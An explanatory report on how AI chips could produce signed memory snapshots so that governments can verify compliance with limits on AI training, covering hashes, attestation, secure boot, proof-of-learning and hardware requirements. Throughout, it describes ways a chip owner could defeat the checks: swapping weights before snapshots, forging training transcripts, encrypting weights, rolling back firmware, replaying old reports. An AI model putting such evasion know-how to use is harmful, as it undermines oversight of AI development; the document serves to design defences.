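# Trustworthy memory reports from AI chips: the hardware security they need and whether existing chips can provide it

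## What is chip-level reporting, and why would anyone need it?

Chip-level reporting is a proposed way to check whether the owner of a large computing cluster has followed rules on training AI systems. Each AI chip in the cluster would occasionally record what is in its memory and produce a signed statement about the contents, called a memory report. An outside party could later compare the report with the owner's account of what the chips were doing. The idea comes from research on how governments might enforce limits on AI development.

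### What an outsider can and cannot see

A data center big enough to train a leading AI model is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. But finding a data center does not reveal what it is being used for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data.

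Measuring the electricity supply helps only a little, because climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling draw high power for long stretches, just as large training runs do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often a power-based test would raise a false alarm. Existing law mostly relies on the compute figures that developers report. The EU AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers). Ansari found that none of the EU, US and UK approaches had set up an independent technical check on developers' figures.

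The chips' memory is a better place to look, because during training it holds the model. A neural network is a very long list of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them in small steps. The weights at any moment result from the data and settings the developer has used so far. If a verifier has a trustworthy record of the weights from the middle of a run, the developer has to supply a training history that would produce them. In Shavit's scheme, the verifier could use that history to check compliance with limits on total computation, bans on certain training data (such as code for breaking into computers), or limits on what the finished model can do in tests.

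### The prover and the verifier

In the literature, the prover is the party that owns the chips and must show compliance, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Shavit assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", meaning that it may gain by breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still appear compliant. Such a prover will let inspectors in, because refusing would look like guilt, and will try to make the evidence show compliance.

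A prover might report to a verifier in two settings. In the domestic one, a government regulator checks a company's claims. Suppose the law requires approval for training runs above a certain size, and a company says it used its cluster all spring to answer customers' questions with an old model. To check this, the regulator can rely on courts, fines and record-keeping duties, much as a financial regulator does.

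In the other setting, one state checks another and has no courts to fall back on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot confirm that rivals are doing the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them behind. Shavit cites nuclear inspections as a precedent. The same types of centrifuge produce uranium for reactors and for bombs, yet international inspectors verify what states do with them.

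The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let its parties keep running existing AI services on their chips as long as supervision could confirm that use. If the available methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. Under terms like these, better verification is worth money to an honest prover, who could keep running chips that would otherwise be switched off.

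The prover also has to worry that a verifier, especially a foreign one, might use the inspection to steal its model weights, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. A workable report therefore has to commit the prover to the contents of the memory without revealing them.

### The parts of the machine

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-center processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as the H100 or Google's TPU. It works alongside a general-purpose processor, the host CPU, which among other things feeds it training data and saves results to disk. Its working data is kept in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is in the same package as the accelerator's processor so that data can move between the two very quickly.

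Large models do not fit in the HBM of one accelerator. A model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each needs 800 gigabytes for the weights alone, so a developer using accelerators with 80 gigabytes each must spread the weights over at least ten. The part stored on one accelerator is called a weight shard. A snapshot is a copy of the accelerator's memory, or of its shard, at a single moment.

Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip. Because it runs beneath the owner's programs, it can limit what they do. Shavit notes that NVIDIA once used firmware to restrict cryptocurrency mining on its graphics processors. For memory reporting, the firmware would take the snapshot regardless of which program the owner was running.

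### Hashes, signatures and the chain of checks

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, and a change anywhere in the file produces a different hash. Under the common function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, or to work back from the hash to a file as unpredictable as a set of weights. A chip can therefore reduce an 80-gigabyte snapshot to 32 bytes and send only those, which addresses the prover's worry about theft. If the verifier later demands the snapshot for a closer check in some protected setting, the prover cannot substitute another one, because the hash would not match.

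A hash doesn't show who made it, so the chip also needs to add a digital signature. The chip signs a message with a secret private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the message hasn't changed since it was signed. If the prover alters one digit of a signed hash before it reaches the verifier, the check fails. The signature reliably identifies the chip only if the private key never leaves it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes an owner who reads the key out of one chip and loads it onto another, which can then respond as if it were the first chip from a different location.

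The verifier also needs to know that trustworthy firmware made the report. One piece of software can check another, but the first check has to depend on the root of trust, which is the fixed circuit, code and key on which all of a chip's later security checks rest. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes the root of trust as "implicitly trusted" and advises keeping it as small as possible. Designers often put its code in read-only memory so that an attacker cannot rewrite it, but then the manufacturer cannot fix mistakes in it either.

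Secure boot builds on the root of trust. When the chip starts, the fixed code checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before letting it run. That piece then checks the next, and so on. A chip with working secure boot refuses to run firmware that the approving party (normally the manufacturer) has not signed. iPhones use secure boot, and "jailbreaking" an iPhone means getting around it.

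All of this happens inside the machine, where a distant verifier can't see it. Attestation solves this problem by providing a signed proof, which the verifier can check remotely, of which device is responding and which firmware it runs. In cloud computing, for example, a customer can already withhold the key to her encrypted data until the rented server proves that it is running the software she expects. In memory reporting, the verifier would compare the attested firmware with the version that takes accurate snapshots.

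A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called a secure enclave, is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner or operator is not meant to read or alter. The iPhone stores its face recognition data in one. Confidential computing is the commercial use of TEEs to hide a customer's data from the machine's operator. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried it with the AI company Anthropic to run safety tests confidentially.

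### Three words for physical protection

A chip's owner can physically attack it with probes, lasers or a soldering iron. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to open or alter. Tamper-evident hardware shows marks after someone has tampered with it, like the seal on a medicine bottle. Tamper-responsive hardware destroys its keys when it detects an intrusion, as many card payment terminals do.

Which of these a verifier needs depends on whether it can inspect the chip in person. A broken seal helps only if an inspector eventually looks at the chip, so it is no use to a verifier that only receives messages over a network. Baker and colleagues accordingly treat tamper evidence as the minimum for secure boot in verification, and add that someone must inspect a random sample of chips unless the hardware is also tamper-proof.

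### Location, counting and switching off

The same security features could support other policies, and proposals often combine several policies. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, four include on-chip verification of some kind, and four include kill switches. Memory reporting differs from each of the other policies in what it gives the verifier.

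A chip would prove its location by answering signed challenges from servers at known places. The delay in each answer would put an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. A regulator could use this to check that a chip sold to one country has not been moved to another, but would learn nothing about what the chip is computing.

A chip could count its own arithmetic operations, or just its clock cycles, and sign the total. This suits a rule with a numerical threshold, but a count can't be used to enforce a rule about training data or about what a model can do, because a permitted model and a forbidden one can take the same number of operations. A memory report shows what was on the chip at one moment, but the amount of computation behind it becomes clear only once the prover has accounted for how the weights were produced.

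Switching chips off is a form of enforcement, while the other uses supply evidence. In what O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, a chip accepts a signed licence for a set amount of work and slows down or stops when the licence runs out. Whoever issues the licences has power over the owner's business, or over a country's computing, and Baker and colleagues warn that an adversary could abuse that power. Memory reporting doesn't require such power, so it ought to be easier for a suspicious state to accept, although both reporting and licensing depend on keys and firmware that the owner cannot tamper with.

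### Where the idea came from

In April 2020, 59 authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of a workshop the year before on how AI developers could back up their claims with evidence. One of its ten recommendations was that industry and academia develop hardware security features for AI accelerators. Secure enclaves already existed on general-purpose hardware, but AI work was moving to specialised chips that had none. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* attributed this gap to cost. A chip designer would have to pay for the security work again with each new design, and makers of AI chips were often smaller firms that sold fewer units over which to spread the cost.

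Their purpose was mainly privacy. They wanted to protect users' data and developers' models from theft, and the guarantee they found most promising was that a model would never leave a particular chip. They treated measuring computing power separately, as something AI laboratories might do and publish voluntarily. Neither recommendation involved a chip reporting on its owner.

Shavit took that step three years later, proposing that chip firmware save occasional snapshots of the weights, that developers be required to keep records explaining those snapshots, and that governments track the supply of chips so that nobody can train on unregistered ones. He said the design had open problems and asked for criticism and counter-proposals.

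### The owner as the suspect

Using chip security to check whether rules are followed, rather than to protect data, changes who the attacker is. An iPhone's owner wants the enclave to work because it protects her face data from thieves. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much past work on chip security served users in this way, whereas under monitoring the users themselves may be the attackers. The prover keeps the chips in its own building, controls the host CPU, the network and the power supply, and can send a few chips to a laboratory for as long as it likes.

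Shavit writes that hardware security specialists generally expect that an attacker with unlimited physical access could undermine both attestation and the enforcement of signed firmware. He therefore proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips afterwards, reasoning that most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide.

Rival states also have to worry that a chip was sabotaged during its design or manufacture. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of methods for detecting such sabotage, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The paper therefore avoids relying on any processor that both sides must trust, and proposes taps on the cables between the data center and the outside world. These taps can catch the results of a secret training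 run as they leave the data center, but do not directly prevent the run. A memory report could detect the run itself, provided that the verifier can trust a report from a chip that the prover has held the whole time.

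## How would a chip record and report what is in its memory?

During training, each accelerator updates its share of the model's weights by overwriting them with slightly adjusted numbers, so its memory always holds the latest version. Shavit proposed that firmware save a copy of these weights at rare, random moments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites only his paper for the idea and estimates that it would take one to five years to develop.

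### Taking the snapshot

Shavit's procedure runs as follows:

1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. The chip sends a copy of its weight shard to the host CPU, which saves the copy in long-term storage that the prover controls.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the same stretch of memory, using a public hash function that both sides have agreed on. It uses the chip's own processing power, which keeps this step cheap.
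4. The firmware puts the hash out of the prover's reach. It either writes the hash to permanent memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to, or signs it with the chip's private key and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
5. The chip resumes work. If it sent the hash to a server, it first waits for the server to acknowledge receipt.

A data center with no connection to the outside world would keep the hashes on its chips until an inspector reads them. If the chips can reach a server, they would send it each hash, and the verifier would have it within moments. Each chip would then stop working until the server acknowledged the hash, so the prover could not block the message and keep using the chip. The server would have to sign its acknowledgements, because the prover runs the local network and could otherwise forge them.

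In his worked figures, Shavit assumes 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or one every ten days on average. By the standard formula for random events with a steady rate, about 5% of chips (e^−3) would go a whole month without one. A training run on 1,000 chips would still leave about 3,000 snapshots in that month, and the verifier needs to find only one of them, so it can inspect a sample of the chips.

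### Why the moment has to be random

If the firmware took its snapshots at noon on the first of each month, the prover could evade them with very little effort or downtime. Shortly before noon, it could replace the real weights in the chip's memory with those of a permitted model, then swap them back a minute later.

In Shavit's design, the firmware has a small, constant chance of triggering a snapshot at every clock cycle, so the prover cannot use the time since the last snapshot to predict the next one. To be sure of avoiding detection, the prover would have to keep the forbidden weights out of memory at all times, which would prevent it from training them.

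Shavit also considered having a central server tell the chips when to take a snapshot. But the signal would have to cross the prover's network, where the prover could delay it long enough to swap the weights.

### Why a hash is enough

The prover keeps the full copy of the shard and has a strong incentive to tamper with it. But the verifier can check the copy against the hash, and an altered copy would count against the prover as much as a missing one.

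An honest prover has to preserve these copies. It can't delete a shard and recreate it by repeating the training, because tiny hardware differences make two runs of the same program produce different results, and the new shard would not match the hash.

### From a hash to a training history

A shard on its own means little to the verifier, because it is a list of millions or billions of numbers from a model whose other parts the verifier has not seen. But training is nearly deterministic, so the same starting weights, data and settings lead to almost the same result. Hardly any other list of that length would come out of a genuine training run.

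Shavit therefore requires the prover to explain each snapshot with a training transcript. The transcript contains the training data in the order it was used, the settings (including the seed that generated the random starting weights), and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved during training. The prover has to keep transcripts even for small runs, because a shard from a small run can look just like one from a large run.

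Repeating the whole run to check the transcript would take as much compute as the original training, so the verifier repeats only short pieces of it. This method is called proof-of-learning, and Jia and colleagues published it in 2021 as a way for developers to prove that a model was theirs. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random. It then picks pairs of checkpoints that are k updates apart, starts from the earlier one, and trains on the data listed in the transcript. If the later checkpoint in the transcript has weights W and the rerun produces W′, the piece passes when the distance ‖W − W′‖ is below a small tolerance ε, which allows for hardware noise.

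The tolerance applies only to the rerun. The shard the prover hands over must match the chip's hash exactly, and the rerun must then come close to that shard.

The prover will not want to show its data and weights to the verifier. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust, with no link to the outside world and no permanent storage. The prover first submits only hashes of the transcript. Later it brings the real files to the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, reruns the chosen pieces and outputs "passed" or "failed". The cluster can then check whether the run followed the rules. For rules about training data, checking a random sample of the data may be enough.

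### Could the prover invent a history?

The prover might write a false transcript that passes these checks. A crude attempt would be to claim that the shard was the random starting point and that no training had happened yet. A better one would be to present one long run as many short runs, each starting where the previous one stopped, so that none exceeds the legal limit. Shavit would block both by requiring every run to start from weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short seed using a known random number generator. Scher and Thiergart add that a certified random process may also have to set the order of the training data.

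The prover could also be required to commit to its data and settings before training starts, by having the chip log a hash of them. It cannot know then which weights a later snapshot will record, so it cannot build a false history that leads to them. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The prover then has to submit its transcript without knowing every test the verifier will run.

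None of this is a proof. Other researchers have found false transcripts that pass the original proof-of-learning checks, and memory reporting is a harder problem than the one Jia and colleagues considered. They were worried about a thief who has the finished model but not its training history. Here the cheat is the developer, who knows the real history and may be willing to spend more computing power on the forgery than on the training. Shavit defined what a solution would have to achieve (a check that costs the verifier at most J, and that nobody can fool for less than F) and left finding one to future work. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can show that a given transcript is the only feasible one for a set of weights. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to fool partial reruns as an open problem.

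### Proof-of-training work since 2023

Some researchers are trying to replace the reruns with cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. *zkDL* (2023) claims to give the first such proof for deep learning training. If these proofs took little computation, the prover could show that its transcript leads to its weights, and nobody would need a trusted cluster.

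*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes such methods as usually too slow to be practical, and quotes zkDL's own figure of just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a single update of a 400-billion-weight model would take around eleven hours to prove, and a training run has many thousands of updates. Not everyone agrees that these methods are impractical. The bibliography of *Training Witnesses* includes a 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

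Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a little further training, is easier to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the forms of fine-tuning that need less compute change only a small add-on, the adapter, and leave the large base model fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof for this case that fails if the developer swaps in unapproved data, skips an update or changes a setting. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the proofs reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

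Other recent work still relies on reruns but tries to make them require less computation or harder to cheat. *SEDULity* (2025) describes a blockchain scheme in which each verifier repeats a few randomly chosen stages of training and compares a hash of the result with the hash the prover filed. With an ordinary hash, the two match only if the rerun reproduces the weights exactly, so even small differences caused by hardware noise make the check fail.

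Liu and Sharma's system comes closest to what a memory report needs. At every update, their software projects the weights onto a fixed set of directions and hashes the result to record a short fingerprint. It also reruns a random 1% of the updates. If each update had an independent 1% chance of being rerun, a prover who cheated on 500 updates would have a 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, chance of going undetected, though one who cheated on a single update would usually go undetected. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the system caught almost every attempt to add, remove or replace training data in amounts large enough to matter. At the 2-billion scale, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory.

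The system was built to help researchers trust each other's papers. It runs on the trainer's own machine, where a deliberately scrambled program signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or alter this program, but a state that wanted to hide a training run would put far more effort into breaking it than a dishonest researcher would. Protected firmware on the chip could sign the records instead, but then the result would again depend on the chip's security. The largest model in their tests so far is also a small fraction of the size of a leading one.

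### Finding the weights

The firmware can only hash the weights if it can find them. An accelerator's memory also holds training data, intermediate results and the optimizer state (the running averages that training programs use to decide the size of each adjustment to the weights). The layout of all this in memory varies between programs.

Shavit suggests two ways around this. The chip could log the region where the prover says the weights are, and a copy of the compiled program running on it. The verifier would later match that program to the prover's source code and work out where the program actually put the weights. Alternatively, the prover could submit its program in advance to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check where the weights go and sign the program. The firmware would then run only signed programs, as an iPhone runs only apps that Apple has approved. Shavit calls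 this second option more invasive, and it would be awkward for developers who change their code several times a day.

Baker and colleagues propose a version in which the prover, whenever it loads a job, declares whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model) and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. System software then compares the declaration with the code and with how data moves during the job.

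This approach depends on that comparison, because a cheating prover could otherwise declare a region containing a harmless model and keep the real one elsewhere. Hashing the whole memory would prevent this, because the verifier could later use the trusted cluster to search the full copy for weights. But the prover would have to store much more data, much of it short-lived intermediate results that are hard to account for afterwards.

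### Telling training from other computing

Accelerators also do non-AI work, such as climate modelling. A memory snapshot from a climate model contains no weights and does not correspond to any training transcript. A prover could therefore claim that a forbidden training run is a climate simulation and so has no transcript.

In 2023 Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell the two apart, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until someone found one. The guarantee would then cover only the chips the prover agrees to have monitored. He hoped verifiers could press provers to include more chips over time.

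In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to identify which jobs on a chip were ML training. It used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across 162 different jobs on nine chip models, it was right 98.2% of the time. They also devised 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chip down, mixing training with inference, or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs that the classifier had not been trained on.

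The lower figures matter more, since a prover with something to hide would choose the disguise that works best. False alarms are also a problem, because the classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training. At that rate, a verifier watching 100,000 chips on permitted work would have some 3,000 to investigate. The method also shares a weakness with the memory report, because Rahman and Tajdari assume that when the suspect owns the chips, the hardware stops the owner from falsifying the readings.

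An external sensor avoids that assumption. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) measured the electric current with a probe 10 million times a second. He could separate training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models outside the classifier's training set. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip writes its new weights. He also disguised training as inference in four ways, and a classifier prepared for such disguises caught at least 99% of the training in three of them. Gargiulo says this is not a full test against a determined opponent.

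Memory reports could also help distinguish training from inference. Training changes the weights and inference does not, so different weights in two snapshots from one chip suggest either training or a change of model. Scher and Thiergart list this as a possible test but say it is unclear how to build it or how reliable it would be. They rule out a simpler test that would treat low numerical precision as a sign of inference, because some developers have trained large models with only eight bits per weight.

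The most practical use of these classifiers is probably to decide which snapshots to examine more closely. Snapshots from a chip that is reported to be modelling the climate, but whose current draw resembles that of a training run, would be good ones to examine first.

### Quantised, encrypted and moved weights

The same model can take many forms in memory. Developers often quantise a finished model, rounding its weights to fewer bits so it takes less space and runs faster. A hash of the rounded weights does not resemble a hash of the originals, even though the two models behave almost identically.

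An honest prover can handle this by declaring how it rounded the weights. The trusted cluster can then repeat the rounding on the original model and compare hashes. The declaration would also have to cover the order of the weights in memory and any padding between them. If the rounding involves randomness, the prover would have to save the seed.

Encryption is a harder case because a cheating prover could keep its weights encrypted in memory and decrypt each piece only when the processor needs it. A snapshot would then look like random numbers. Decryption would slow the run, but a simple disguise might slow it only a little. For instance, adding a secret pattern of numbers to the weights would defeat a direct comparison, and undoing it takes one subtraction per weight.

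Scrambling the data in memory defeats the check if the verifier has to recognise forbidden weights. But if the prover has to account for everything in the snapshot, any scrambled data it can't explain counts against it. The training transcript relies on the same requirement, which is weaker wherever the rules let some chips do non-AI work that the prover doesn't have to explain. Baker and colleagues list verifying code, models and data locations despite possible obfuscation among the main unsolved problems for on-chip verification.

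Ordinary training programs also move data all the time, though moving weights to dodge a particular snapshot fails if the timing is truly random. Liu and Sharma's software, for example, saves space on the accelerator by moving optimizer state to the host's memory, a common technique. Other programs fetch shards from neighbouring chips and discard them a fraction of a second later, so a snapshot might show a chip holding its own shard, another chip's, or parts of both. The verifier would need to know where each piece should be at each stage of an update, and would also have to check the host if the program keeps weights there.

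### Inference and reinforcement learning

Shavit designed his scheme for large training runs. AI companies also use many chips to run finished models for customers and to do reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores.

Inference is easier to check than training, and Shavit calls it a particularly straightforward case. The weights don't change, so the verifier doesn't need to rerun anything. If a company says a cluster is serving a certain approved model, each chip's hash should always match the hash of the corresponding shard of that model, provided the verifier knows the shard's format and layout.

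Such a match would show which model was on the chip, but not what anyone asked it, what it answered or how much it was used. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a way to check an individual answer. The verifier picks a random path through the network, from an output back to the input, and checks the arithmetic at each point along it. The method assumes that the prover committed to the right weights beforehand. A memory report could supply that commitment if the chip produced it in the form the method needs.

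An unchanged model does not rule out training. Fine-tuning with an adapter changes the small adapter but leaves the base model fixed, so a report that covered only the base model would look exactly like one made during inference.

Reinforcement learning combines inference and training. Some chips run the current model to produce attempts at a task, while others use the scored attempts to update it. A chip in the first group mostly does inference and occasionally receives new weights. Its snapshots would look like those from a chip at a company that keeps deploying new versions of its model.

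Reinforcement learning also makes the transcript harder to check. The model produces its own training data during training, so the prover can't commit to the data in advance, and Shavit says it is not obvious how to extend that safeguard to this case. If the prover saved every attempt and score, the verifier could repeat the updates, but this would only show that the updates follow from the saved attempts. To confirm that the attempts are real, the verifier would also have to repeat some of the inference, along with whatever produced the scores, which might be another model or a program that runs code. This matters because some of the rules Shavit has in mind apply directly to reinforcement learning, such as a limit on how much of it a model may receive in writing code.

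### What snapshots would cost

In a large training run, each chip needs results from the others before the next update, so when one chip freezes, the rest soon have to wait for it. Pauses that would hardly matter on a single machine can therefore add up across a big cluster.

Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and each chip can read its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second and send data to its host at 64 gigabytes a second, roughly the nominal peak rates for an H100. Reading the full memory takes about 24 milliseconds, and copying it to the host takes 1.25 seconds. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, the cluster takes 10,000 snapshots a day. If each snapshot stalls the whole run and no two overlap, the losses are as follows.

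| What the run waits for | Pause per snapshot | Total per day | Share of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the memory | 24 milliseconds | about 240 seconds | 0.3% |
| Copying it to the host | 1.25 seconds | 12,500 seconds | 14% |

Shavit suggests that provers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% overhead. Reading memory alone adds well under 1%, while copying it adds close to 20%.

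The 24 milliseconds is a minimum because it assumes that the chip can compute the hash as fast as it reads the data. A function like SHA-256 processes its input in order, so to reach that speed the firmware would have to split the memory into many blocks, hash them in parallel and then hash the results together. If the chip also had to wait a tenth of a second at each pause for a server's acknowledgement, the run would lose another 1,000 seconds a day, or 1.2%, which is a reason to keep the hashes on the chip.

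Asynchronous copying would remove most of the longer delay. Once the firmware has the hash, the prover can't change the contents without detection, so security doesn't require the chip to stay frozen while the copy travels to the host, as long as the copy is exact. The chip could duplicate the shard within its own memory, if it has room, and send the duplicate while training continues. Or, because weights stay the same between updates, it could send them while it computes the next update. If the copy finished before that update was due, the run would lose little more than the time for reading and hashing. Liu and Sharma similarly copy data while the chips communicate with each other, although they tested this on only two GPUs.

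Taking all the snapshots at the same moment would interrupt the run even less, stopping it for 1.25 seconds once every ten days. But the 100,000 chips would then need a signal to stop, and the prover could delay it. The chips could instead compute a shared secret schedule, but a prover who extracted it from one chip would know the timing for all of them.

Storing the copies would be a bigger burden than the lost time suggests. Ten thousand 80-gigabyte copies a day come to 800 terabytes, or 24 petabytes a month, and the prover has to keep them until the verifier has finished its checks. Saving only the weights would take less space, but the firmware would have to be able to find them reliably.

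## What must the hardware guarantee before a report can be believed?

Suppose a company tells a regulator that its cluster is answering customers' questions with an approved model, when the cluster is training a forbidden one. Accurate memory reports would expose the company, so it has to make the chips send false reports or none.

No published standard specifies what a chip must do to prevent this. Shavit's scheme assumes that the chip checks its firmware's signature, attests to which firmware is running and refuses older versions. It also assumes that the firmware can sign and encrypt messages, interrupt the chip, read its memory and run code on its processor. The eight requirements below build on these assumptions, and each blocks a particular way the company could cheat.

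Much of the research on remotely checking a device's memory concerns small devices such as sensors, where the attacker is malware and the owner wants to find it. *SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026), for example, does not try to defend against physical attacks or attempts to shut the device down. Its methods are still useful here, but a prover that owns the chips can physically attack them or shut them down.

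### 1. Identity

The company could write a program that imitates one of its chips and always reports the approved model. The verifier would believe it only if the program had that chip's private key. Each chip therefore needs its own key that nobody can extract. If every chip of one type shared a key, the company could extract it from one chip and imitate them all.

O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate the key itself. A key made elsewhere could be copied onto the chip and the original deleted, but someone else would hold it for a while. The verifier also needs a trustworthy list of the matching public keys, because otherwise the company could invent a key. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, part of the documentation for an open-source root-of-trust design, offers two solutions. The chip's maker can sign a certificate for each key, or the chip can sign its own certificate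 and the verifier can look the key up in a trusted registry.

### 2. Firmware control

The company could also install firmware that hashes a stored copy of the approved model instead of the real memory. Secure boot blocks unsigned firmware, but the maker may have signed earlier versions that don't make memory reports, and those signatures are still valid. The chip therefore also needs anti-rollback protection, which blocks these older versions.

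One way to do this is to record the minimum version in fuses, which a chip can burn but not restore. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification describes an open root of trust that chip designers can build into data-center processors. Its fuses include 128 bits for the firmware's security version, a hash of the maker's public keys, and bits for cancelling some of those keys. The specification also includes a single fuse bit that turns off version checking, so a verifier would have to know how that bit was set on every chip.

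### 3. Attestation

With secure boot alone, the verifier can't tell which of the maker's signed firmware versions a chip is running. The company might run a version that lacks the reporting feature all year and install the reporting version just before an inspection. To prevent this, Shavit suggests making chips attest at an earlier date that their firmware has been updated.

The root of trust must compute the firmware's hash before starting it, because a tampered version could report the approved version's hash as its own. Some designs also tie the chip's keys to these hashes. In OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the chip derives a key from a secret root key, a hash of its start-up code, its device identifier and several other values. Different start-up code would produce a different key, and the verifier would not recognise its signatures.

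Attestation also has to cover the chip's settings. The Caliptra specification notes that debug features can give an operator access to a chip's raw, unencrypted registers. With those features on, the company could run the approved firmware and still tamper with the data the firmware was processing.

### 4. Memory access

Even approved firmware can read the wrong memory. Programs usually refer to memory by virtual addresses, which a table translates into physical locations. If the company's software controlled the reporting firmware's table, it could direct the firmware to a copy of the approved model. The firmware therefore needs its own path to every physical location in the HBM, one that the workload cannot block or redirect.

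The memory's contents must also not change while the firmware reads them. Otherwise the company could wait until the firmware had read one half of the memory, then move the forbidden weights there from the other half. The host CPU and neighbouring chips may be able to write to the chip's memory directly, so stopping the chip's own programs isn't enough. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) describes VRASED, a design for very small processors in which a circuit watches for forbidden operations, including direct writes, and resets the processor if it detects one.

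SMARM, the method that Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon build on, lets the device keep working during the check. It divides the memory into n blocks and reads them in a secret random order, pausing other software during each read but letting it run between reads. Malware that fits in one block can move to a random block after each read, but each time it has a 1/n chance of being in the block the device reads next. Its chance of escaping the whole check is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37% when n is large. Running the check seven times reduces that chance to less than one in a thousand.

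A weight shard would be much easier to detect than malware that fits in one block. By the same reasoning, something that fills k blocks goes undetected with a probability of roughly e^−k, which is under 1 in 20,000 for ten blocks, and a shard might fill thousands. During training, though, the chip still has to freeze. If the weights change between block reads, the hash covers a mixture of old and new weights that never existed together, and no training transcript could reproduce it. Shuffled reading could work without a freeze for inference, where the weights stay the same.

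### 5. Unpredictable timing

A constant chance of a snapshot at every clock cycle is only unpredictable if the prover can't read or influence the chip's random numbers. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, face a similar problem with small devices that regularly measure their own memory. They suggest using the device's secret key to generate irregular waiting times and hiding the timer from other software. In their example, the wait before the next measurement is

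wait = x mod (U − L) + L

where x is a number that looks random to anyone without the key, L is the shortest possible wait and U is the upper limit.

The minimum wait would weaken memory reporting, because after each snapshot the company could load the forbidden weights for L seconds with no risk of another snapshot. With Shavit's constant chance of a snapshot, there is no such safe period.

The prover must also get no warning of a snapshot. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon point out that malware that doesn't know the schedule can still erase itself when it detects an incoming request. An H100 can overwrite its entire memory in about 24 milliseconds, so the firmware has to stop the workload in much less time than that.

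### 6. Protected record

Once a chip has made an incriminating record, the company could try to edit it, delete it or send an older one in its place. The signature exposes any edit, and malware can't forge a replacement without the key, so a device using ERASMUS can keep its records in unprotected memory. Carpent and colleagues describe missing or altered records as "self-incriminating". A chip would need protected storage for little more than its key and a counter.

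The signature doesn't stop the company from resending an old report. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, describes an attacker who requests a report from a clean device, infects the device, and answers the verifier's next request with the saved report. The usual defence is a nonce, a fresh random number that the verifier sends and the chip includes in the signed report. In *Privacy-from-Birth* (2022), the number instead rises with every request. The device stores the latest number in protected memory and rejects any request whose number isn't higher.

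Nonces are hard to use with snapshots taken at random times, because the verifier doesn't know when to send a nonce. The chip could add one when the verifier collects the records, but this would only show that the signature was new. *RFC 9334*, a general design for attestation, warns that a device may have produced the signed values long before it signed them.

It also describes a method that fits better, in which a server regularly sends out a new number, called an epoch ID. If the chip included the latest epoch ID in each record, the verifier would know that the snapshot was no older than that ID. If the company held back new IDs, the verifier would notice the old ones in the reports.

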